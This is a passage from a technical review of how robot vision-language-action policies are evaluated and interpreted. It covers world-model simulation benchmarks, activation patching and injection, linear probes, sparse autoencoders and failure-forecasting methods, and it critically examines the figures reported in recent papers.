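To reduce hallucinated success, Yin and colleagues at Princeton University trained their world model on a robot's own play. A vision-language model suggested tasks for the objects on the table, and a VLA attempted them, often clumsily. The robot could play for up to eight hours without supervision, and the resulting 30 hours of data contained many missed grasps, slips and collisions.

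They then tested the world model with 18 policies that handled a bowl, a carrot, a toy bear, some blocks and a towel. Each policy made 20 runs on the real robot and 50 in the world model. The correlation between real and predicted success rates was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. The predicted mix of failures also broadly matched the real one for several policies. The same group had trained all 18 policies, partly on deliberately poor or scarce demonstrations, to get a wide range of success rates. The world model's training data came from a separate play policy, which is a strength, but the data showed the same sets of objects as the tests. The result is therefore good evidence for using a world model in a laboratory whose objects appear in its training data, but weaker evidence for using one in an unfamiliar kitchen.

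Random variation in the real trials makes a world model look slightly worse than it is. With only 20 real runs, a policy whose true success rate is 50% will often score 40% or 60%. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a large bias. If three policies really succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time and a world model predicts 50%, 65% and 80%, the correlation is 1. The designer would choose the best policy but would expect the worst one to succeed more than twice as often as it does.

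Tu and colleagues report an even higher correlation, 0.983, for their own world model, HF-WM. They tested six policies from RoboArena, a public leaderboard, so they didn't choose how the policies were trained. Each policy had made 90 runs on real robots. For each run, they gave HF-WM the first image and the policy's actions, then used GPT-5 to classify the task as a success or failure from the generated video.

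This test wasn't a closed loop, because the policies had chosen those actions while looking at real pictures. The actions therefore already contain information about what happened. For example, a robot that misses the can and reaches back for it produces a different sequence of commands from one that lifts the can straight away. The test showed that HF-WM could predict the outcome once it had the actions, but a designer with an untested policy doesn't have them yet. The sample is also small. With six policies, a measured correlation of 0.983 is compatible with a true one from about 0.85 to almost 1. The corresponding range for the 18 policies at Princeton is about 0.69 to 0.95. These ranges overlap, so the higher figure doesn't show that HF-WM is the better simulator.

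Ma and colleagues, at the company GigaAI and Tsinghua University, compared seven world models in a closed loop. They chained together 324,000 generated video segments, enough for about 11,000 to 16,000 complete runs at 20 to 30 segments each. They then built their own world model, GigaWorld-1, which agreed with the outcomes of real runs 14.9% better than strong existing models. The real runs used versions of GigaBrain, GigaAI's own policy, so the comparison would be more convincing with policies from other makers.

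Their annotators scored each generated run from 0 to 3. A run with the right outcome gets 2 points even if objects bend or collide in impossible ways, while a run with the wrong outcome gets at most 1. This is reasonable if the designer only wants to know the success rate, but a video can end with the soup on the floor, as the real run did, and still show the wrong cause of the spill.

### Right about success, wrong about failure

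Suppose a robot drops a cloth it was supposed to put in a basket, but the world model shows it picking up the basket instead of the cloth. Both runs count as failures, so the success rates match. But an engineer who trusts the world model will work on how the robot chooses its target, when the problem is its grip. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how often world models make this mistake.

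Researchers ran seven existing world models in a closed loop and compared them with two conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot. The main comparison used five policies and 20 two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, with 50 runs for each combination. Three of the policies were versions of π0.5 trained on different amounts of data. Two experts labelled each failure by the stage at which it happened and by whether the policy chose the wrong thing to do or did the right thing badly.

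Results from fifty runs can vary by chance, so the researchers also repeated the RoboTwin runs from the same starting scenes. The first row of the table shows how closely the two sets of RoboTwin runs matched. The correlations are calculated across the five policies within each task, then averaged over the tasks. The last column gives the average error, in percentage points, in how often each type of failure occurred.

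| | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failures by stage | Error in failure types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs in RoboTwin | 0.942 | 0.903 | 6.1 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 15.9 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 18.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 17.1 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 | 21.1 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 23.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 | 33.5 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 22.4 |

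DW05 was moderately good at predicting which policies succeed more often, but almost useless for predicting which ones fail at which stage. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, the policy FastWAM failed while grasping the small block in 66% of RoboTwin runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would have tried to improve placing instead of grasping.

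Most of these world models also predicted success rates poorly, whereas the correlation at Princeton was 0.88. This is probably partly because the Princeton figure covers policies for several tasks together. A world model that captured only that towels are harder than blocks could get some correlation across tasks, but none when comparing policies on a single task. The Princeton world model had also trained on 30 hours of play with the objects in its tests. A world model's success in one laboratory therefore may not carry over to another set of tasks.

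Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tested whether world models can find the point at which a small change in the scene makes a policy fail. They looked for pairs of similar scenes in which the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then remeasured those rates with fresh runs. In one pair, LingBot-VLA-v2 always succeeded in adjusting a bottle turned to −60° and always failed at −80°. Four of the seven world models predicted a higher success rate at −80°, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

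Over 60 such pairs in RoboTwin, the world models predicted too small a difference in 95.2% of cases. But the researchers had picked scenes where the real difference was large, so even a world model with purely random errors would usually predict a smaller one. They didn't test how often the models predict a sudden drop where there isn't one. The models also often got the direction of the difference wrong. At best, they predicted it correctly in 75.8% of pairs when the size of an object changed, 68.5% when its position changed and 59.0% when it was turned. Repeat runs in RoboTwin gave the right direction at least 95% of the time.

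### What each method lets a designer foresee

The methods reach different parts of what a designer may want to know about a robot.

| Method | Average success rate | Kind of failure | Exact movement | Untested scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials | yes, with a known margin of error | the common kinds, if someone records them | no | no |
| Perturbed benchmarks | yes, in simulation, for each kind of change | yes | roughly, if the policy repeats a learned movement | similar changes only |
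| Predictive red teaming | an estimate for each changed condition | no | no | changes that show up in the pictures |
| Learned world models | sometimes, for familiar objects | not reliably | no | not reliably |

World models are the only method here that could in principle show the exact movement in advance, because they generate a video of each run. But the video would have to stay accurate through every round, and the errors about failure stage in WorldFailBench show that it often doesn't.

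A designer with little robot time can use a world model to decide which policy to try first, as long as some real trials have shown that the model ranks similar policies correctly on similar objects. The designer can use perturbed benchmarks to choose which changes to include in the real runs. For a kitchen robot, varying the camera position and the arm's starting pose over 50 runs would be more useful than repeating the same scene 50 times, though the result would be an average over those conditions, not a bound for any one of them.

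## Replacing internal activations to see what drives the robot

An engineer watching the robot reach for the missing bottle of salad dressing in Zhou and colleagues' study couldn't tell whether the network had failed to detect that the bottle was gone or had detected it but not used the information. To find out, researchers can change the network's activations during a run and measure how the arm's path changes.

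A network splits its input into tokens, which are small pieces such as a word or a patch of a picture. Each layer produces a separate set of activations for each token. In activation patching, researchers copy some of these activations from one run into another:

1. They give the policy a picture with an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction "pick up the banana". They save the activations. This is the donor run.
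2. They give the policy the same picture and the instruction "pick up the apple". In this recipient run, the arm heads left.
3. They repeat the recipient run, but at a chosen layer they overwrite the activations of chosen tokens with those from the donor run. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. They compare the arm's new path with its path in step 2.

If the arm now heads right, the copied activations are enough to change its target. If the path stays the same, it is less clear what the result shows, because other tokens or layers may carry the same information.

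### Measuring how far the path moves

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes over 775,000 patches in three VLAs with public weights: π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. The researchers scored each patch by the normalized trajectory shift,

E = (p − o)·(r − o) / |r − o|²

Here o is the recipient's original path, p is its path after the patch, and r is the reference path the arm takes in the recipient's scene when the instruction names the other object. Each path is a list of positions calculated from the predicted commands. All runs start from the same random noise, so the noise can't cause the differences between paths.

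Suppose the reference path lies 20 cm to the right of the original, and the patch moves the path 14 cm to the right. Then E = (14 × 20)/20² = 0.7, so the patch moves the path 70% of the way to the reference. An E of 0 means the path does not move towards the reference, and an E of 1 means it moves all the way there.

If the patch also raised the path by 10 cm, E would still be 0.7, because the formula ignores movement at right angles to the reference direction. The researchers therefore also measured the total distance the path moved, and the same layers had the largest effects. A more basic limit is that E is undefined when r equals o, so it can only describe scenes in which naming a different object changes where the arm goes.

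### Which object, and where it is

A patch that sends the arm to the banana could have transferred the layout of the scene, the identity of the requested object, or the location of the target. To tell these apart, the researchers photographed 13 pairs of household objects, each in two layouts with left and right swapped, and used three kinds of donor run. In the table, the recipient's picture has the apple on the left and the banana on the right, and its instruction asks for the apple. The last three columns give the direction the arm should move.

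| Donor run | If the patch carries the layout | If it carries the object | If it carries the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| objects exchanged, "banana" | right | right | left |
| same picture, "banana" | left | right | right |
| objects exchanged, "apple" | right | left | right |

In the first row, the donor's banana is on the left, where the recipient's apple is, so copying the target's location changes nothing. But if the patch represents a banana, the arm should head right, where the banana is in the recipient's picture.

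Patches to the word for the object in early layers matched the "object" column. Patches to early image tokens matched the "layout" column, and patching those from the more important camera moved the path almost all the way to the reference. In later layers, patches to the text matched the "location" column. By then, the network had combined the word with the picture and stored the result on the tokens of the instruction and the surrounding text.

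At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, patching just four tokens produced 89% of the effect of patching nearly all the text. The four were the object's name and, more surprisingly, the full stop after the instruction and two occurrences of "the". An engineer who inspected only the activations for "apple" would miss part of the information about where the apple is.

In π0.5, image tokens in the middle layers also carry the target's location, probably because they can take in information from the instruction. In the other two models, the image tokens come before the instruction, so they can't take in information from it, and changing the instruction doesn't change their activations at all.

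These results are good evidence that the three networks can look up a named object's location in the picture. However, the tests covered only two possible locations and only the first step of a task, when both objects are in view and the arm is in its starting position. They can't show what the networks compute later, such as when the gripper is closing on the apple.

### A narrow channel into the action expert

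In all three models, the backbone passes activations to the action expert at every layer, so MolmoBot has 36 of these connections and π0.5 has 18. The researchers patched the connections one at a time and in adjacent groups of three, using donors whose target was in a different place. The table gives the largest average shift for each model.

| Model | Best single connection | Best three neighbours |
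|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | over 0.5 | nearly 0.7 |
| π0.5 | over 0.35 | over 0.7 |
| MolmoAct2 | nearly 0.3 | over 0.4 |

Patching most connections outside a band of one to three layers had little effect. The researchers call this band the action-conditioning interface. When the donor's target was a different object in the same place, patching the interface shifted the path by at most 0.022. The action expert therefore seems to receive the target's location.

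Alternatively, the object and the layout might both pass through the interface, and the action expert might combine them. To test this, the researchers separately patched the image, the object's name and the text in the backbone at the same depth. If the action expert combined them, replacing only the name should still have redirected the arm. With the target in the same place, none of these patches shifted the path by more than 0.05.

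They then used the result to predict which connections a robot could do without. They trained a new MolmoBot with only connections 23 to 25, and it succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the released version with all 36. It also needed a third less computation. To check that the choice of layer mattered, they adapted the released version to use a single connection, with the same amount of extra training each time. It succeeded 44.5% of the time with connection 24 and 17.8% with connection 12. On a real arm, a π0.5 limited to 3 of its 18 connections succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the full version.

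Like Beer's prediction about wider diamonds, this one came from examining the inside of a network, and a test could have proved it wrong. It concerns a design change, though, and doesn't identify which rollouts will fail. The comparison would also be stronger if it included more than one layer from outside the interface.

Training may have moved information into the smaller MolmoBot's remaining connections, so its success doesn't show that the original uses only three connections. Patching every connection in the original models except the strongest still moved the path noticeably. An engineer who monitored only the interface of an unmodified robot could therefore miss some of what influences the arm.

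### Injecting a whole task

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced activations throughout each rollout. They recorded π0.5's activations while it did one task, A, in simulation, then gave it the scene and instruction of another task, B. At every step of B, they overwrote the output of the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with the activations recorded at the same step of A. The robot followed A's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed B in 2.6%.

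To decide which task the robot was following, they compared the direction of its commands with those from ordinary runs of A and B. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The score for a step is

Δ = similarity to A − similarity to B.

With similarities of 0.80 and 0.30, Δ is 0.50 and the step counts for A. With 0.62 and 0.60, Δ is 0.02 and the step is a tie, as is any step with Δ between −0.05 and 0.05. The main override rate leaves out ties, so it can be high even when few steps clearly favour A. If 36 of 100 steps favoured A, 4 favoured B and 60 were ties, the rate would be 36 out of 40, or 90%. Grant and colleagues therefore also report a rate that includes ties and counts every step with Δ above zero in A's favour.

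| Model | Override rate, ties left out | Rate with ties included | Share of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8%* | 32.7%* |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 20.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7%* | 5.6%* |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

\* Calculated from the gripper's velocity instead of the commands.

Ties hardly affect the rate for π0.5, but they do affect X-VLA's, which is 39.5% when calculated from the commands with ties included. Few of GR00T's steps were ties, so the fall in its rate from 57.0% to 6.7% has another cause. Its commands often resembled those in A, while its gripper moved more as it would in B.

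SmolVLA's 52.1% averages two experiments. Injecting activations into its action expert gave 78.6%, and injecting them into its backbone gave 25.6%. The injections into SmolVLA also replaced only part of each layer's output. So the gap between 99.6% and 52.1% is weak evidence that SmolVLA's design makes it harder to override.

A high override rate also doesn't mean the robot traced A's path accurately. When Grant and colleagues injected A's activations in a shuffled order, the rate for one version of π0.5 fell only from 100% to 87%. They also compared the shapes of the paths in 338 episodes, and 87% were closer to A's. On long tasks, only 46% were closer, possibly because injection often cut the run short.

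Grant and colleagues injected random activations of the same overall size as the recorded ones to test whether any large disturbance could have pushed the robot into a familiar movement. The robot then resembled A about half the time, as expected by chance, so the effect depends on what the recorded activations contain.

### On a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e industrial arm, using a π0.5 that they had trained on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, including putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The table shows how often the arm did the recorded task instead of the one in the instruction.

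| Injected activations | Recorded stacking, told to move the toy | Recorded toy, told to stack |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight runs that didn't count as the toy task, the arm also reached for the toy first, and it did something else only after failing to grasp it.

They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the gripper went to the old position and closed there. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. The injected activations came from a run recorded before the swap, though an onlooker might think the robot had confused the colours.

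Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 uses a "coordinate-bound motor program", a stored movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace. They think this explains the failures that Zhou and colleagues found when they moved objects.

The injection experiments don't support that much, because overwriting the last layer leaves the new scene almost no way to affect the commands. The injected activations fix every change that the action expert makes to its starting noise. Suppose one number in task A's chunk started at 0.4 and ended at 1.0, a total change of 0.6. If the new run starts at −0.2, it ends at 0.4, whatever the camera shows, and if it starts at 0.4, it ends at exactly 1.0. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation, where reusing the starting noise reproduced A's commands exactly. They also reused the noise on the real arm.

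Even a robot that tracked objects perfectly would fail the moved-object test in the same way, because its last layer would have to contain commands for one particular movement, and replaying them would send the arm to the old position. Without injection, the π0.5 on the UR10e did reach for the moved object. The 50 runs therefore show that the last layers carry commands for a particular place, but not that the policy normally ignores where objects are.

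Grant and colleagues also tested weaker injections, which leave the new scene some influence. They mixed the recorded activations with the current ones at both layers, in 35 episodes per setting. With 25% recorded activations, 4 episodes followed A, and with 50%, 34 did. But mixing at two layers in a row probably gives the recording more weight than 25% or 50%. If the last layer mostly passes on what it receives, about 75% of the activations after the second 50% mix come from A, so it is unsurprising that the commands resembled A's.

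The better evidence for replayed movements comes from robots with unaltered activations, such as the one that closed its gripper where the salad dressing used to be.

### Different stages of one computation

Differences in which layer was changed explain much of the apparent conflict between the claim that a VLA replays coordinates and the claim that it selects objects by meaning. After a patch to the word "banana" in an early layer, the network still has to find the banana in the current picture, whereas an injection into the last layer comes after the network has already turned an object into a movement.

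Grant and colleagues' own experiments on the backbone fit this account. When they replaced π0.5's instruction with filler words in scenes where several tasks were possible, the model completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes. They then added a single pattern of activations to layer 2 of the backbone, calculated from the difference between runs with the real instruction and runs with the filler. The model now completed the task in 113 of 150 episodes, close to the 139 it completed with the real instruction. It completed only 6 with a random pattern and 2 with a pattern from another task. This early layer therefore carries information about which task to do.

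The two groups disagree about where the network computes the target's location. Grant and colleagues assign the choice of goal to the backbone and the coordinates to the action expert. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* instead reports that the backbone computes the location and passes it to the action expert. For π0.5, the patches at the interface are more direct evidence, because they changed only what the backbone passed on and still moved the target. Grant and colleagues' clearest evidence about coordinates in the action expert comes from SmolVLA, which may work differently.

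They also found that changing the object's name in an unchanged scene had no detectable effect on where π0.5's gripper ended up, in three sets of 60 to 220 episodes. In the other study, though, patching the name did redirect π0.5. A likely reason for the difference is that Grant and colleagues used versions of π0.5 trained on LIBERO, where a policy can often do well without the object's name. The same design can therefore select objects by name after one kind of training and mostly repeat familiar movements after another, so an engineer would have to test the version that will run on the robot.

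### When the words make no difference

In Grant and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time without an instruction, compared with 91.0% normally, on a group of LIBERO tasks where the scene gives good clues about the goal. On a group where ten tasks share one scene, removing the instruction cut success from 92.6% to 5.8%. The instruction thus matters most when the scene leaves the goal unclear. Even then, the robot may not follow the instruction's meaning. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes.

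One possible explanation is that the words never get into the network's activations. Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) tested this on OpenVLA in *STAGE*. When they kept the scene fixed and changed which object the instruction named, the next action changed noticeably in only 6.8% of 600 cases. A change counted as noticeable if it was larger than 95% of those caused by harmless rewording, so rewording alone would score about 5%. In a similar test where the instruction identified the object by its position relative to another, the action changed in 7.7% of cases.

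In that second test, Jin and colleagues could still identify the intended object from OpenVLA's activations with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to read information out of a network, but this information had little effect on the arm. An engineer who finds the word "banana" in the activations therefore can't conclude that the robot will reach for the banana. Another VLA, Octo, changed its action in 42.7% of the object swaps, so the weakness varies a good deal between models.

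In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) looked for the layers where words affect the action expert. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that wasn't there, and deleting the text. They then measured how much restoring the original activations at each layer changed the error in the predicted actions.

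Reversed directions and missing instructions strongly affected both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Naming an absent object had much less effect, and in GR00T it had about as little as using a synonym. The effects were strongest in the early layers of GR00T's action expert, and in the earliest and some later layers of π0.5.

Most of these measurements use attribution patching, a faster approximation of full patching. It multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the error at the starting point. Suppose restoring an activation raises it from 1 to 3, and at 1 the error falls by 0.1 per unit. The estimated fall is then 0.2, but the true fall could be 0.8 if the slope gets steeper on the way. Wulff and Cangelosi compared the estimates with full patching on selected layers. The correlation was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, where the estimates for reversed directions had the wrong sign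 at several layers. The map of π0.5's layers is therefore much less reliable than GR00T's.

They also scored every prediction against the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right" and the policy correctly predicts a movement to the right, its error goes up. The experiment can therefore show that a word influences the movement, but not that the robot responds to it correctly.

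### Using patches to foresee failures

Grant and colleagues suggest a rule for diagnosing faults. If the robot goes confidently to the wrong place, the action expert is probably at fault, and if the robot never commits to a movement, the backbone probably is. They derived the rule from failures they caused by injection. It looks unreliable for ordinary failures, because patching a single word in the backbone can also send the arm confidently to the wrong object.

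Injected activations also differ from those that occur naturally. Grant and colleagues measured how far activations in π0.5's action expert lay from the usual range, and set a limit that 95% of natural activations fell within. At the first of the two injected layers, only 0.4% of injected activations fell within it. The random activations were at least as unusual and didn't produce task A, so unusualness alone can't explain the override. But a network's response to activations it would almost never produce may be a poor guide to how it fails in normal use.

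Patching is more useful for predicting the kind of failure than for predicting the success rate or the exact movement. If an early patch to the object's name doesn't redirect the arm, a designer can expect the robot to pick up the usual object when someone asks for a different one. The designer would still have to confirm this in trials.

These methods require access to the network's activations, so researchers have worked on a handful of open models. Grant and colleagues point out that nobody has used the methods to test whether π0.7's new abilities come from recombining skills or from a larger stock of memorised movements.

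## Reading internal features and forecasting failures from them

Patching shows which activations move the arm, but not what any one of them represents. If an engineer could read the activations during a run and see that the network was about to close the gripper without representing the can as within reach, there might be time to stop the arm.

### Three ways to read activations

To train a linear probe, an engineer records the network's activations together with a measurable quantity, such as the gripper's height. A program then fits one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is as close as possible to the measured height. An accurate probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information. In OpenVLA, for example, a probe could identify the object, but the object had little effect on how the arm moved.

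The second method, projection onto the vocabulary, needs no training. Each layer of a backbone has a feed-forward part, whose output is a sum of fixed vectors vᵢ, each multiplied by the activation aᵢ of one neuron:

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Each vᵢ has the same form as the vector from which a language model computes its next word, so researchers can calculate which words vᵢ would make most likely. For one neuron in PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0 is based on, the top words include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

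A layer usually represents more quantities than it has neurons, so many neurons mix several of them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that tries to separate them. For each set of activations x it calculates the strengths fᵢ of a large number of features, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x as

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i and b is a constant. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few features active. It uses no labels, so someone has to name the features afterwards, often by looking at the moments when each one is strongest.

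| Method | What researchers train | What they get | How they test for a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | one weight per activation, from labelled examples | the value of a chosen quantity | push the activations in the direction of the weights |
| Vocabulary projection | nothing | words for each neuron | hold the neuron at a high value |
| Sparse autoencoder | features and their directions, without labels | a few active features at each moment | strengthen a feature or set it to zero |

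A feature can be active every time the gripper closes without causing it to close, just as the motor makes a sound each time but muting it wouldn't keep the gripper open. To test whether a feature affects the robot's movement, researchers change it during a run and check whether the robot moves in the way its label describes. For comparison, they also change random features by the same amount.

### Steering speed, height and grasps

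In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used vocabulary projection to look for neurons related to speed and direction. They ran OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks while holding groups of 10 or 20 neurons at high values. The gripper moved on average 27.7% further when they did this with neurons whose top words relate to "fast" than with "slow" neurons. Across ten comparisons, the effect ranged from roughly zero to large.

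They then trained π0-FAST, a relative of π0, to control a UR5 arm, using 75 demonstrations of lifting a toy penguin to various heights and putting it in a basket, and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate at various speeds. The instructions didn't mention height or speed. Over ten rollouts per setting, steering with the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and steering with the "slow" neurons produced the smallest commanded movements, while the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. Random neurons also had little effect, which suggests that the choice of neurons mattered. But in the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, which the researchers compared with the commands the steered network would have given. The test therefore doesn't show that a slowed robot would still finish the task.

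In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four VLAs and scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average. For the gripper's position, R² was between 0.81 and 1.00. This is unsurprising, since three of the four models receive measurements of the arm as input. The probes were much less accurate for the next action, which is what a designer would want to foresee, and they did worse on real recordings than on simulated ones.

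To steer the robot, Buurmeijer and colleagues change the activations just enough to bring a probe's reading into a chosen range. If the weights are w, the change is

u = (target − reading) · w / ‖w‖²

For example, take two activations, 3 and 4, and a probe with weights 2 and 1 that reads the lift height as 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 cm. To raise the reading to 20 cm, the formula adds 10 × (2, 1)/5 = (4, 2). The activations become 7 and 6, and the reading becomes 2 × 7 + 6 = 20 cm. The formula guarantees this reading, but the arm will lift higher only if the later layers use the activations as the probe does.

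The table shows the percentage of runs in which π0.5 did what the researchers preferred. The wine bottle task used 100 simulated runs, and the other tasks used 50 runs per method on a real arm.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Changed instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Probe and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp a coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
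| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

These are large effects, and the robot still picked up the objects. But 50 runs are too few to rule out occasional wrong choices. The researchers also fitted the probes to runs of the unmodified policy on the same tasks, so the results don't show that a probe for forks and bananas would work in another kitchen. Directly restricting the commanded movement also worked well for simple limits on lift height, and it didn't require access to the activations.

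### General and memorised features

Probes can find only what researchers chose to look for. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs to find features in π0.5 and OpenVLA without choosing them in advance. The paper calls a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as grasping an object, in many scenes, and memorised if it responds to only one episode, scene or narrow version of a task.

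There were thousands of features, so Swann and colleagues labelled 30 by hand and fitted a formula to classify the rest. For networks trained on LIBERO, the formula is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89n + 1.80c + 0.52m − 0.36r)

Here n is the number of times the feature switches on per episode, c is the share of episodes in which it appears, m is its typical peak strength, and r is the share of the episode each activation lasts. As before, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A feature that switches on briefly for each grasp and release might have n = 2, c = 0.9, m = 1 and r = 0.1, which gives 0.84. One that appears in only a few similar episodes, but stays on through most of each, might have n = 1, c = 0.05, m = 1 and r = 0.8, which gives 0.12.

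| Network and training data | Features | General |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, one part of LIBERO | 9,389 | 0.4% |
| π0.5, LIBERO (130 tasks) | 7,175 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID (1,545 tasks, real robot) | 6,649 | 10.8% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training data leads to more general features. That is plausible, but they fitted a separate formula for DROID, which gives some features higher scores. A feature with n = 1, c = 0.5, m = 1 and r = 0.1 scores 0.28 on the LIBERO formula and 0.60 on the DROID one. There is a reason for the difference, since a feature that appears in half of DROID's episodes appears in more varied scenes. Even so, some of the rise from 2.6% to 10.8% may come from the formula.

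The low shares may also depend on how researchers train the SAE. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) points out that Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens at each moment before training theirs. When Ahmed and colleagues processed each token separately, they found many features whose names remained accurate in new runs. This makes the figures in the table a less reliable measure of how much a robot will generalise, though it doesn't establish what share of the network is memorised.

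### When a good reconstruction stops the robot

Averaging across tokens is especially harmful in the action expert, which has a separate token for each future action in a chunk. If three of these tokens have activations of 2, 4 and 6, their average is 4. An SAE that rebuilds this average as 3.9 is only 2.5% off, but putting 3.9 back into all three tokens removes the differences between the three actions. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grant and colleagues found SAEs had to process tokens separately to preserve a VLA's actions.

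Training SAEs on separate tokens doesn't always solve the problem. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues trained SAEs this way, then replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions while the robot worked. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE reproduced 99.9% of the variation in the activations, yet success on simulated tasks fell from 68% to 0%. OpenVLA chooses each of the seven numbers in a command from 256 possible values, and a small error can make it choose the wrong one. In failed runs the arm typically stopped moving, so the next picture was the same as the last and the network repeated its mistake. π0.5, which outputs continuous numbers, kept a success rate above 95% at every layer they tested.

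To avoid damaging the network this way, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues kept the original activations and added only the effect of changing one feature. Scaling feature i by α adds (α − 1)fᵢdᵢ to the activations, so setting α = 0 removes the feature's contribution and leaves everything else unchanged.

They chose which features to test by finding turning points in the gripper's path, such as a grasp or a release, and looking for features that changed sharply at those moments. At OpenVLA's last layer, removing one such feature lowered the success rate by 19.2 percentage points on average. Removing a feature that was highly active throughout the task lowered it by 4.5 points, and removing a random one did not lower it. In π0.5's backbone, no selection method found features that made much difference on their own. In its action expert, removing a single highly ranked feature usually brought the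 success rate close to zero, while removing a random one lowered it by between 0.7 and 23.4 points.

Those drops show that the features matter but not what they mean, since removing anything the robot needs would lower its success rate. Removing features chosen for one task lowered success on other tasks by nearly the same amount, so many of them probably belong to computations that several tasks share.

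Strengthening a feature can be more informative. When Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues multiplied one highly ranked feature in π0.5 by 1.5, the arm lifted a bowl 7.2 cm higher and still succeeded in all 20 runs. But in a different bowl task, a feature they picked at random raised the lift by 6.1 cm, and all 30 runs succeeded. The experiment is good evidence that single features can change how a robot does a task, but it only weakly supports the ranking as a way to find them.

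### Irrelevant parts of the picture

All these methods look for the meaning of activations, but a designer may be able to forecast something without it. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each part of the camera image influences the next action:

1. The policy calculates an action from the original picture.
2. A program blurs a random selection of patches, and the policy calculates the action again.
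3. After 100 such selections, each patch gets a score based on how much the action changed when that patch was blurred.
4. The program takes the highest-scoring patches and calculates what share of them lies on things that don't matter for the task, such as walls, reflections or unrelated objects.

If 5 of the 20 most influential patches lie on the kitchen wall, the wall's share is 25%. A robot that relies on the wall's appearance may fail when someone repaints the wall.

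Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained π0.5 on 3,600 simulated episodes and tested it on 41 tasks, 23 of them new to it. They ran each task 25 times under each of five random seeds. The correlation between the irrelevant share and the success rate was −0.77, so a linear fit would account for about 59% of the variation in success.

This is promising for predicting the average success rate on an untested task, because the method needs pictures of the task but no completed runs. However, −0.77 was the strongest of five correlations, each using a different cut-off for "most influential", and all five come from one policy. The correlation also combines familiar and new tasks. If π0.5 does better on familiar tasks and also relies less on the background there, that alone would produce a correlation, even if the irrelevant share were no use for distinguishing easy new tasks from hard ones. A designer would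 need the correlation among the new tasks alone to check whether it is useful for that.

The calculation takes about 5.2 seconds per decision, compared with 0.08 seconds for the policy itself. An engineer can use it before deployment, but it is too slow to stop an arm that is already moving.

### Alarms during a run

A faster approach is to train a detector on activations from successful and failed runs. According to Ahmed and colleagues, SAFE, a 2025 detector, showed that a VLA's activations contain information about whether a task is failing. They add that most such detectors reduce this information to a single score, so an engineer learns that something is wrong but not what.

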